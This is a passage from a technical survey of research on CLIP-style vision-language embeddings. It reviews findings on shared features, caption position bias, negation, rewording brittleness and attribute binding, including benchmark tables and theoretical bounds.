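Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, obtained a different result by adding a small term to the autoencoder's training. The term rewards the autoencoder for activating the same features for an image and its caption. It is based on the idea that a truly shared feature should have the same energy, or average squared activation, in images as in texts. In tests on artificial data with known features, adding the term did not create shared features where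 none existed, and it helped the autoencoder recover existing ones better than a standard autoencoder did.

They applied the method to six CLIP and SigLIP models, using a million LAION embeddings. Most features were active for both images and texts, and these accounted for almost all of the alignment between matching pairs. They included colours and actions as well as objects, so the shared part of the space does represent attributes. Features active in only one modality recorded details such as bad cropping in pictures or patterns of names in captions. A handful of these were very strong and nearly constant, and they produced most of the gap between image and text embeddings.

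Removing all the single-modality features nearly closed the gap. Retrieval recall fell by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models, but by 0.125 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Removing these features does less damage than deleting raw dimensions because a dimension can mix shared and unshared content, which the autoencoder is meant to separate. The results apply to the autoencoder's reconstructions, which captured between 74% and 89% of the variation in the embeddings. The remaining variation could contain more features, either shared or single-modality.

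The encoders in Qin and colleagues' sparse CLIP models produce sparse features directly, without reconstruction, by using an embedding 72 times as wide as usual and allowing no negative entries. Most of the resulting features responded to both images and texts, and this was already true after 1% of training. What a feature represented could still change a great deal after that. One responded first to red fruits and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them.

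Qin and colleagues suggest that sparsity also leads these models to focus on the main object. Compared with an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data, the sparse models were better at naming an object inside a marked box but worse at matching COCO photographs with captions, which often describe several things. Qin and colleagues caution that findings from sparse models do not transfer directly to ordinary CLIP models, which may organise the same content differently.

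## What the text embedding keeps of a caption

The text encoder condenses a caption into one vector, so a CLIP model can match images only against the information in that vector. To find out what the vector keeps, researchers edit captions and measure how much the embedding or the resulting ranking of images changes. Ideally, only edits that change the meaning would matter, but adding "not" to a caption often changes little, while a rewording that keeps the meaning can change a lot.

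The encoder splits a caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's CLIP accepts at most 77 of them. Each token starts as a vector for the token itself plus a learned vector for its position. Each layer then mixes information between tokens through a weighted average, whose weights are called attention. In OpenAI's CLIP, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the vector at the end-of-text marker becomes the embedding. This design could favour some positions over others, and so could the training data, because short captions give the vectors for late positions little training.

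### Objects named first

The simplest captions for testing position are lists of objects. Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, built a set of about 190,000 images called ComCO. Each image shows two to five of 72 everyday objects and has a caption such as "pizza and apple and desk". For each position in the list, they trained a linear probe to name the object from the caption's embedding. They also compared each caption with texts naming a single object and recorded which of the caption's objects came closest. The table gives the results for captions with five objects, in percent:

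| Model and test | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32, probe accuracy | 91 | 16 | 13 | 20 | 39 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, probe accuracy | 86 | 22 | 19 | 28 | 68 |
| SigLIP, probe accuracy | 98 | 71 | 32 | 5 | 6 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32, closest object | 45 | 27 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, closest object | 38 | 25 | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| SigLIP, closest object | 56 | 19 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

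The first object scored highest in both tests for all eight models. The difference was smaller in captions with two objects, where probes on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 identified the first object correctly 97% of the time and the second 85%.

The image encoder favours large objects in a similar way. Each ComCO image has one object larger than the rest. In images with five objects, probes on the ViT-B/32 image embeddings identified the large one almost every time and each small one only 18% to 23% of the time.

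Abbasi and colleagues explain the text embedding's emphasis on the first object by the image embedding's emphasis on the largest. If people name large objects first, embeddings with these two emphases will match. To check the premise, they took 200,000 random image-caption pairs from LAION, used a language model to list the objects in each caption, and measured the objects' areas with a segmentation tool. Larger objects tended to come earlier in the captions, as they did in COCO's.

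This correlation fits the explanation but cannot establish it. A direct test would be to retrain on captions with the objects in random order. The encoder's design seems to matter for the last object, which probes recover better than the middle ones in OpenAI's models. The last object comes right before the end marker, whose vector becomes the embedding. In SigLIP, where tokens can attend in both directions, probes don't recover the last object better than the middle ones, though SigLIP was also trained on different data. Probes recover the first object best in SigLIP too, so that effect does not depend on tokens attending only backwards.

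The order of objects also affects image generators that use CLIP's text encoder. When Abbasi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand prompts with four objects each, an object detector found the first object in 58% of the images and the fourth in 35%. Results were less regular for longer captions. When a template surrounded each object with ornate description, probes still generally did best on the first object, but for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the second of two objects from a simpler image set was the closest match 61% of the time.

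The proposed fix is to encode each object separately and combine the embeddings. This raised accuracy at matching ComCO images with captions from 52% to 89% for OpenAI's CLIP and from 72% to 99% for SigLIP. The encoder can evidently represent the objects one at a time, but it loses information when it processes them together. The method needs captions that split neatly at "and", which few real captions do.

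### The opening sentence of long captions

Long captions usually begin with a sentence that summarises the image and continue with details. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, tested whether CLIP models can use information that comes later. They took the first two sentences of captions from DOCCI, a set of detailed image descriptions. These two-sentence captions averaged 47 tokens, well within the token limit. They then added one to five copies of "This is a photo." to the front, which moved the informative words back without adding information. Retrieval accuracy fell for OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, most steeply for the two SigLIP models. Swapping the two sentences also lowered accuracy in all four, by 8.5 points for SigLIP 2.

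Long-CLIP raises the caption limit to 248 tokens by stretching the position vectors and fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on long captions. Its score still fell by 9.7 points when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences, and by 17.1 when they deleted the first. The swap is better evidence that sentence order matters, because deletion also removes information. Attention from the end marker was highest for the earliest tokens and declined steadily after about the tenth.

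Fine-tuning on long captions may fail to correct this because a caption's summary is often enough to pick out the right image in a batch. In Long-CLIP, images were on average slightly more similar to the summary alone (0.320) than to the full caption (0.308).

The proposed fix, DeBias-CLIP, trains on each complete caption and on a second version that omits the summary, contains a random selection of the remaining sentences, and starts after a random amount of padding. On Urban1k, a set of street scenes with long captions, DeBias-CLIP found the right image for 93.0% of captions, compared with 82.7% for Long-CLIP after equally long training. Omitting the summary accounted for nearly all of the gain, since that step alone gave 92.6%. The drop caused by swapping sentences on DOCCI shrank from 9.7 to 3.5 points.

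Lavoie and colleagues also examined two changes to the encoder's design. TULIP, another long-caption model, replaces the position vectors with a scheme based on the distance between tokens. It lost 7.3 points in the swap test, while DeBias-CLIP lost 2.0 at the same model size. Long-CLIP lost 11.0 points when it averaged the vectors of all tokens, compared with 10.4 when it used only the end marker's vector.

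The bias thus fell when the captions changed but not when these parts of the design did. But every model in the comparison started from CLIP weights that already had the bias, so an encoder with a different design might still avoid it if trained from scratch. The new captions also did not remove all of the bias. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 still lost more than 6 points from the swap after DeBias training.

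### Wrong details that raise the score

If a photograph shows a dog but no skateboard, "a dog on a skateboard" should score lower than "a dog", but *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP often scores the longer, false text higher. The researchers added one plausible but false detail to a short correct phrase. Language models proposed the details, and the researchers checked the 1,437 final comparisons by hand.

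On the main set of COCO images, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored the correct phrase higher than the one with a false detail in 34.0% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 40.2% when the false detail was about another object or its attributes, and 27.8% when it was about a relation.

The result for relations may arise because the embedding records objects but not how they relate. These false details involve objects named in the original caption and change only the relation, as in "elephants away from the log" for elephants near a log. Suppose the embedding has one axis for elephants, one for logs and none for relations. The image is then at (0.71, 0.71). Its similarity is 0.71 with "elephants", at (1, 0), but 1 with the false text, which scores higher because it names both objects in the image. This cannot explain the other cases, most of which add a wrong object.

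To check whether CLIP simply scores longer texts higher, Kargi and colleagues added a third text with a correct detail. The text with the correct detail should score highest, the short phrase next and the one with the false detail lowest. CLIP produced this order in 18.9% of cases, barely more than the 16.7% expected from random ordering.

The proposed fix, CS-CLIP, breaks each training caption into short phrases and pairs each with a false counterpart, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". The loss trains the model to score the true phrase higher than the false one for the image. Accuracy rose to 76.4% overall and 79.2% for relations. CS-CLIP also ranked three texts in the correct order in 58.2% of cases, so it had not just learned to prefer short ones.

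Kargi and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see which mattered. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO gave 43.8%. Adding the true phrases gave 46.0%, and adding their false counterparts as well gave 76.2%. The encoders' design was the same throughout, so the design does not prevent CLIP from penalising false details. CLIP needed to train on wrong texts that were close enough to the right ones, which ordinary batches seldom contain.

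Some of the improvement depends on the type of false phrase. Training on phrases from a different language model gave 60.4% for relations on the same test. The improvement also doesn't come from the text encoder alone. Relation accuracy reached 50.6% when only the text encoder was fine-tuned, 47.1% with only the image encoder, and 79.2% with both. The method lowered average zero-shot accuracy from 63.6% to 59.9%, though ordinary fine-tuning on COCO alone lowered it to 62.0%.

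### Negation

A search for "a beach with no people" should exclude beaches with people. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested such queries with NegBench, a collection of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model chooses among four descriptions of what an image does or doesn't include. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 39.2% on COCO images, where random guessing would score 25%.

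On another image set, VOC2007, the model was right 82% of the time when the correct answer named only things in the image, but 3% of the time when the correct answer contained only a negation. The second score is far below chance, which suggests a systematic error. Many of the wrong options negate an object that is present, so a model that ignores "not" matches them to the image. Larger models did no better.

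The embeddings show the same problem. For each of several objects, Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negative texts. In a two-dimensional projection, the two groups overlapped for CLIP but separated for an encoder trained only on text, so a text encoder can distinguish them with suitable training. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of CLIP's text encoder that process the word "no", so CLIP doesn't ignore negation entirely.

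CLIP's training data contains few useful examples of negation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in 0.70% of LAION-400M captions, often in phrases unrelated to anything visible, such as a promise that a recipe for ribs will not fail. In their keyword search, Kamath and colleagues matched 0.8% of LAION-2B captions, most of which did not describe something visibly missing from the image.

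To test whether more examples help, Alhamoud and colleagues used a language model to add absent objects to CC12M captions, after an object detector had confirmed the absence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on the results and tested it on COCO. The retrieval columns give the percentage of queries for which the right image was among the top five:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary queries | Queries with negation | Multiple choice |
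|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original CC12M captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| The same, plus multiple-choice training | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on the original captions, which seldom contain negation, also produced two thirds of the gain on negated queries. A negated query still describes what is present, so better object matching can raise retrieval scores without better handling of negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to retrieval scores in general. It also applies to *HANCLIP* (2026), where retraining raised OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 326 to 362 on a sum of six retrieval percentages. The multiple-choice scores are better evidence about negation, because training on ordinary captions lowered them and training on negated captions raised them.

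Park and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and fine-tuned only the text encoder, on 229,000 pairs with negated captions. For ViT-L/14, accuracy at choosing between a text that affirms an object's presence and one that denies it rose from 66.9% to 79.6%. Accuracy at choosing which of two image regions fits a negated phrase rose from 57.3% to 63.0%. Chance is 50% in both tests. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 73%. The image embeddings therefore already contained information that a better text encoder could use, but accuracy at choosing the region remained low.

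That remaining weakness could come from the design. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, cite a theoretical result by Kang and colleagues that one shared space cannot faithfully represent more than one of four things: basic descriptions, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. Stuart and Wolf's theorem says that two encoders can approximate any pattern of scores given enough dimensions, which suggests that such a limit requires conditions beyond the use of two encoders. *Not Just What's There* (2026) adds components for negation to CLIP but leaves the original weights unchanged, to avoid damaging what the model has already learned.

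### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Tran and Rossetto studied the opposite problem, in which the embedding changes but the meaning does not. They ran 190 video-search queries against about a million still frames, then repeated the searches with typing errors, changed punctuation, shortened queries, synonyms and paraphrases. Their measure of instability runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common, and gives more weight to the top results. The estimated baseline across seven models was 0.568.

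Paraphrasing queries, substituting synonyms and reducing queries to keywords changed the rankings most. Shuffling the keywords mattered less than dropping the other words, which suggests that the encoders depend more on which words appear than on their order. But some of these edits change the meaning. For example, a query reduced to its nouns no longer specifies an action. The measure also doesn't distinguish worse results from merely different ones.

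Small edits such as an added full stop changed the rankings less, but by more than their effect on the embedding would suggest. Tran and Rossetto call this brittleness and measure it as

$$B=\log\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the query and its edited version}}$$

Suppose the embeddings of different queries are 0.5 apart on average. A paraphrase that moves the embedding by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.7 has a brittleness of log 1.75, or 0.56. A full stop that moves it by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2 has a brittleness of log 10, or 2.3. A high value can reflect close scores rather than a flaw in the text encoder, because many of a million frames have nearly equal scores and a tiny movement can reorder them.

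The best evidence on causes comes from two versions of the same ViT-H/14 model. The one fine-tuned to resist character-level changes was more stable and less brittle, so training can reduce the problem without a new design. A model with a large language model as its text encoder was also more stable overall and coped better with paraphrases, but it did poorly on queries reduced to keywords. It differed from the others in both design and training, so we can't tell which explains its results. Tran and Rossetto suggest adding a penalty for brittleness to the training loss, or standardising queries before the encoder processes them.

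## Whether CLIP records which attribute belongs to which object

A photograph of a red car and a blue dog matches the caption "a red car and a blue dog" but not "a blue car and a red dog". The two captions contain the same words, so a model that checks only whether each word fits something in the picture scores them equally. To choose the right caption, a model needs binding, a record of which attribute belongs to which object. Researchers test for binding with swap captions, which exchange attributes or roles while keeping the same words.

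Many papers describe CLIP as a bag-of-words model, meaning that it treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. The contrastive loss doesn't make this behaviour inevitable, because its ideal score distinguishes a caption from a version with the attributes swapped between objects. A trained model could still fail to distinguish them, either because its embeddings don't record which attribute belongs to which object or because the comparison between image and text embeddings doesn't use that information.

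### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested binding in *Winoground* with 400 handmade examples. Each example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption is "the tree is in the shopping cart" and the second has the cart in the tree instead. A model earns the text score on an example if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. The group score requires both. Random scoring would give 25%, 25% and 16.7% respectively. A model that always prefers the more plausible caption gets one of the two images wrong. None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, including CLIP, did much better than chance.

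Some Winoground examples are hard for reasons other than binding. For example, one caption for a picture of a zebra is "it starts with Z and ends with A". *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain wording unlike ordinary captions. Winoground is also too small to give reliable scores for individual attributes or relations.

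*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Its attribution test has 28,748 cases, such as choosing between "the crouched cat and the open door" and a version with the two adjectives exchanged. The relation test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations, such as choosing between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Each photograph is cropped to the two objects. In the order tests, the model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. CLIP's early scores were 62% on attribution, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, where chance is 50%.

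ARO has only one image per case, so a model can often reject the wrong caption without looking at the picture, because the caption is implausible, such as one in which grass eats a horse, or ungrammatical because its words were scrambled. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models with no access to the image beat leading vision-language models on the benchmarks it examined. Its replacement benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, uses language models to write fluent and sensible wrong captions, then filters the examples to reduce the remaining biases. Each wrong caption replaces an object, attribute or relation, swaps two objects or attributes, or adds an object or attribute.

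SugarCrepe also has a shortcut. Some of its wrong captions are made by adding a phrase to the correct one, so a model can usually reject them by preferring the shorter text. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 35 pairs of this type whose captions are equally long.

On these benchmarks, CLIP models still have trouble with swaps. Song and colleagues measured 53.8% on ARO's relations, 61.6% on its attributes and 78.4% on SugarCrepe for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, ran 14 models on five SugarCrepe subsets, leaving out the two with additions. The models included SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP and five that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle such captions better. Chance is again 50%:

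| Change in the wrong caption | Accuracy over 14 models |
|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 64.9% |
| Two attributes swapped | 68.4% |
| Relation replaced | 70.1% |
| Attribute replaced | 82.8% |
| Object replaced | 92.9% |

In SugarCrepe, only the swaps keep the same words in both captions. A model can therefore get a respectable overall score by detecting words that don't fit the image, without recording which attribute belongs to which object.

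### Why ordinary retrieval hides the problem

CLIP models are good at finding the right caption for a photograph in collections such as COCO, where many captions describe several objects and their attributes. To test whether this requires matching attributes to objects, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions. In separate runs, they cut each image into four or nine pieces and rearranged them. For most models, retrieval accuracy fell only slightly.

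Retrieval seldom requires binding because an ordinary collection rarely contains both a scene and a version with its attributes or relations swapped. If only one picture shows a horse and some grass, those two words are enough to find it. CLIP's training is a form of retrieval within a batch, so the same shortcut lowers the training loss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that this training does little to encourage binding. Their experiment does not determine whether the encoders learn it anyway.

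### Binding within images and within texts

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, examined each encoder separately. They used computer-generated scenes of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. They first tested whether CLIP matched each image to the right caption or to the same caption with the attributes swapped. Then, for each kind of object, they trained one linear probe to predict its attribute from the image embedding alone and another to predict it from the text embedding alone. The test scenes contained combinations of objects and attributes that were not in the probes' training data.

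| Dataset | Right caption or swap | Image probe | Text probe | Guessing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12% |

PUG:SPAR always puts certain attributes on the left and others on the right, so probes trained on it could rely on position. Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove this clue, and the results barely changed.

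The last column makes the probes look better than they are, because a probe that knew which two colours were in the scene, but not which object had which, could still be right half the time. As a fairer baseline, Koishigarina and colleagues trained bag-of-words encoders, which recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. Probes on CLIP's embeddings beat this baseline by 30 points for images but only 15 for texts.

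CLIP's embeddings also retain this information in more crowded scenes. As the number of objects grew, text probes stayed above 80%, while image probes fell gradually from about 90% to about 60%. In another test, each image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contained one red sphere, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the red sphere. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected it more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification with captions stayed at chance.

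Both encoders can record binding and still fail to match if they record it in different directions. Suppose the embeddings have three entries. The first stands for the words or objects present, the second holds binding in images, and the third holds binding in texts:

| Scene | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue dog | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Blue car, red dog | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

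A probe can separate the two images perfectly, and likewise the two captions. But each image has a similarity of 0.64 with both captions, so CLIP could only match them by chance. Moving the third entry of each caption's embedding into second place solves the problem, because each image then has a similarity of 1 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a correction of this kind, called LABCLIP. It leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies each text embedding by one matrix, trained on captions and copies with the attributes swapped. Accuracy at choosing the right caption for new test scenes rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The cosine similarity between the image probes' directions and the text probes' directions rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78. Since a matrix cannot add information that the embeddings lack, much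 of CLIP's failure on these scenes must come from how it compares image and text embeddings.

### How CLIP combines colours and shapes

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) examine why the two encoders fail to agree. They first estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that have it in the same position. The sum of two such vectors accounted for 92% of the variance in text embeddings of two-object scenes and 84% in image embeddings. Vectors for single concepts, such as "red" and "cube", accounted for 84% in text and 71% in images. When the averages ignored position, the text figures barely changed, but the image figures fell to 75% for object vectors and 30% for concept vectors. So once position is taken into account, most of an embedding is a bag of concepts, and a smaller part is specific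 to particular combinations.

That smaller part records which attribute belongs to which object. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the embeddings, probes could no longer identify single concepts, but they still identified whole objects 99% of the time for texts and 85% for images. Subtracting the object vectors made the probes fail almost completely at both tasks. Subtracting the "red cube" vector from a scene's embedding and adding the "blue cube" vector gave a result that matched the embedding of the corresponding real scene.

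An encoder could build the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube" by a general rule, or it could learn a separate vector for each combination. To test which CLIP does, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict its embedding of a scene from a list of the scene's colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made entirely of combinations left out of training. Individual colours and shapes were recognisable in the predicted embeddings more than 80% of the time once training covered over 30% of the objects. Accuracy for whole objects never exceeded 20% with CLIP's image encoder, even with the largest networks, and was only slightly higher with the text encoder.

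Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP maps concepts to objects in a complex way that differs from one combination to the next. If so, the image and text encoders share no rule that would give them the same vector for a rarely seen combination. This explanation is plausible, but "complex" here means that the mapping was hard to predict with the methods they tried, including decision trees.

The success of LABCLIP's matrix on CLEVR does not necessarily contradict this account, because CLEVR has only three shapes and eight colours, and so only 24 coloured objects. A 768-by-768 matrix can match 24 pairs of vectors even if no rule connects them. Koishigarina and colleagues did not test the matrix on combinations of colour and shape that were absent from its training data.

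Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to test whether a pair of encoders can learn a general rule. One encoder received descriptions of scenes, and the other received single objects or concepts. With 400 possible objects, the models had to train on about half of the objects before they reliably handled the rest. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

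The successful models combined concepts by something close to multiplication. A small example shows why this helps. Let "red" and "car" both be (1, 1), and let "blue" and "dog" both be (1, −1). Adding all four vectors gives (4, 0) whichever object is red. If the model instead multiplies each colour by its object, entry by entry, and then adds the two products, it gets

$$\text{red}\odot\text{car}+\text{blue}\odot\text{dog}=(2,2),\qquad \text{blue}\odot\text{car}+\text{red}\odot\text{dog}=(2,-2)$$

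where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The two scenes now have different vectors, and the rule works for any colour and object. Across about 500 models, those that handled unseen objects better also fitted a multiplicative formula more closely. All of this training used synthetic data that named each object explicitly, which web captions seldom do, so it proves that two encoders can learn binding but not that more web data would be enough.

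### The claim that no embedding space can do everything

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem lies in the geometry of CLIP's embedding space. In their account, a space that meets the requirements for representing basic content must violate those for attribute binding, spatial relations and negation, however well the encoders are trained.

For binding, the argument begins with an image of two objects. Its embedding should be close to those of both objects and far from those of all others. Kang and colleagues find the vector that maximises the similarities to the two present objects minus the similarities to all absent ones. If the objects are spread evenly over the space, the result is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1. They also require that a red car stay closer to a black car than to any other object, so its vector must be the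 car's vector plus a small shift. To match the word "red", the shift should point towards that word's embedding. Leaving out the rescaling, the scene and its swap then have the same vector:

$$(\text{car}+\varepsilon\,\text{red})+(\text{dog}+\varepsilon\,\text{blue})=(\text{car}+\varepsilon\,\text{blue})+(\text{dog}+\varepsilon\,\text{red})$$

They make a similar argument about negation. They derive that "not a car" must be the exact opposite of "a car". Any two negated texts, such as "not a car" and "not a dog", are then exactly as similar to each other as the original texts. Under the requirements, they should be more similar, because both are true of most things.

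These derivations assume more than the requirements state. Basic content requires only that objects in the image score higher than absent ones. Many vectors satisfy that requirement, and the derivation picks the one that maximises a particular sum. It also assumes that "red" shifts the vectors for a car and a dog in the same direction. Kang and colleagues show that the result survives random deviations from this direction, but this does not cover deviations that depend systematically on the object, as in the multiplicative rule.

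Lo makes the objection precise by proving that an embedding space can both bind attributes to objects and rank present objects above absent ones. Under his conditions, each image's own caption must score higher than the caption of any other scene by a fixed margin, and each object in the image must score higher than each object not in it. An *N*-dimensional space can meet both conditions for scenes of up to *N*/2 objects, which is 256 objects for a 512-dimensional embedding.

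Lo arranges the vectors for single objects so that, for any allowed set of objects, some direction is more similar to their vectors than to any others. Many directions meet this condition for each set, so a scene and its swap can have different ones. Lo gives each image and its caption the same direction, so their similarity is 1, while the image's similarity with every other caption is less than 1. Any proof that CLIP cannot bind therefore needs an additional assumption, such as that the text embedding depends only on which words appear.

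Lo chooses the vectors freely, so his construction does not show whether training would find them. The proof also covers only part of what Kang and colleagues require, because its scenes consist of objects with attributes and do not include spatial relations or negation. Lo leaves open whether the requirement that differently coloured cars stay close together could conflict with the other requirements. For binding, however, the claimed impossibility does not follow from the basic requirements.

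### How little the loss rewards binding

If a suitable space exists, training may still fail to find it because binding hardly affects the loss. Lo measures this effect for a simplified loss, in which each image comes with its own caption and one wrong caption. Let *p* be the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and *q* the probability that a caption drawn at random happens to contain the same objects and attributes. Take any model, and make a second model that gives all captions with the same words their average score. The second model ignores binding, and its loss exceeds the first model's by at most

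$$(p+q)\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

Here Δ is the smallest margin by which the first model scores the right caption above one with different words, and *R* is the largest difference between its scores for captions with the same words.

The bound follows from treating two kinds of wrong caption separately. With probability at most *p* + *q*, the wrong caption has the same words as the right one. The model without binding then gives both captions the same score, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69, while the first model's loss is at least zero. When the words differ, averaging changes each score by at most *R*, so the right caption still leads by at least Δ − 2*R*, and the loss is tiny if that lead is large.

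For *p* + *q* = 0.001, the main term is 0.001 × 0.693, or about 0.0007. If Δ is 12 and *R* is 1, the tail adds about 0.00005. Learning to bind can then lower the loss by less than 0.0008, and capacity limits or an early end to training could easily outweigh so small a gain. Even always preferring the swap would add little to a model's loss. Apart from the tail and accidental matches, the extra loss is *p* times the average score difference between a caption and its swap. This small penalty may help explain why some models score below chance on binding.

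The bound does not apply directly to CLIP, which compares each image with tens of thousands of captions. If *q* were 0.001, a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 33 wrong captions with the same words as the right one. A model without binding would have to divide its probability among 34 captions, which would add about log 34, or 3.5, to its loss. If *q* were one in a million, only about 3% of images would meet such a caption in their batch, and binding would reduce the average loss by roughly 0.02. Lo expects *q* to be vanishingly small for web captions and leaves the case of many wrong captions open. The argument for CLIP therefore depends on how rarely a caption and its swapped version occur in the same batch.

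Lo also cites a companion study in which he varied how often training on COCO included swap captions. As the rate rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on swaps increased from 62% to 70%, and retrieval stayed about the same.

### Similar captions and nested phrases

Another possible obstacle is that a good text encoder should place rewordings of a caption close together. A swap uses the same words as a rewording such as "a blue dog and a red car", so an encoder that pulls similar wording together may also pull the swap in. Lo turns this conflict into a limit. Let *y* be the embedding of a caption and *y′* that of its swap. The margin is the image's similarity to the right caption minus its similarity to the swap. It satisfies

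$$\text{margin}\le\lVert y-y'\rVert\le 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

The first step holds because the image embedding has length 1. The second uses a reference text that lists the same words without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If the caption and its swap each have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ with the reference, both are within √(2δ) of it, so they are within 2√(2δ) of each other.

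Lo measured these quantities for the text encoders of 18 released models, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, δ averaged 0.112, which gives a ceiling of about 0.94, but the caption and its swap were only 0.24 apart, or 25% of the ceiling. Across all 18 models, this distance was between 25% and 35% of the ceiling. Lo infers that the need to keep rewordings together does not explain why these models place a caption and its swap so close together.

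That inference depends heavily on the reference text. An awkward list of words may lie far from any natural caption, which raises δ and therefore the ceiling. The point midway between the caption and its swap favours neither pairing, and using it as the reference would put every model at nearly 100% of its ceiling. Lo excludes the midpoint because the bound would then hold trivially, but he used only one wording for the reference text, and a different one could change the percentages considerably.

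The distance between the two captions can be measured without a reference text, and it limits the margin on every test item. On SugarCrepe, it averaged 0.27 for swapped objects and 0.49 for replaced ones. Average distance and accuracy correlated at 0.99 across the five subsets. But five points are very few, and replacing an object also changes what the model has to find in the image, so distance may not be the cause. The individual items give broader support. When Lo sorted them by distance within each model, accuracy rose steadily from 58% in the lowest tenth to 93% in the highest.

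Across the 14 models, however, average distance on SugarCrepe had almost no correlation with overall accuracy (0.07). A larger distance permits a larger margin, but it isn't enough for good binding, because the image embedding must also point in the right direction.

Lo's last limit concerns nested descriptions, such as a dog whose collar has a blue tag. It applies to codes that build a phrase vector in a fixed way. They multiply each part by a vector for its role, add the results and rescale the sum to length 1, then repeat the process at the next level. If each phrase has *b* parts and there are *D* levels, swapping two of the innermost parts changes the similarity by

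$$2\,b^{-D}$$

when different parts do not interfere with one another. With two parts per phrase, the difference is 1 at one level, 0.5 at two and 0.25 at three. For 512 dimensions, Lo estimates that differences below about 0.44 disappear in noise, which leaves two levels. His version for finite dimensions relies on one estimate that he has not proved. The limit does not apply to encoders in general, since one that follows no such recipe could give every caption in a finite collection its own vector, however deep the nesting.

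### Training on swap captions

The loss rewards binding more if training includes swaps, which are a kind of hard negative, a wrong example that closely resembles the right one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used this idea to fine-tune CLIP on COCO. Their model, NegCLIP, also compares each image with captions whose words they have rearranged, and its batches include very similar images. Koishigarina and colleagues compared it with ordinary CLIP and with LABCLIP, which learned its matrix from the same kind of altered COCO captions:

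| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 81% | 82% |
| ARO, order of COCO captions | 48% | 86% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 75% | 74% |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| COCO retrieval | 30% | 41% | 41% |

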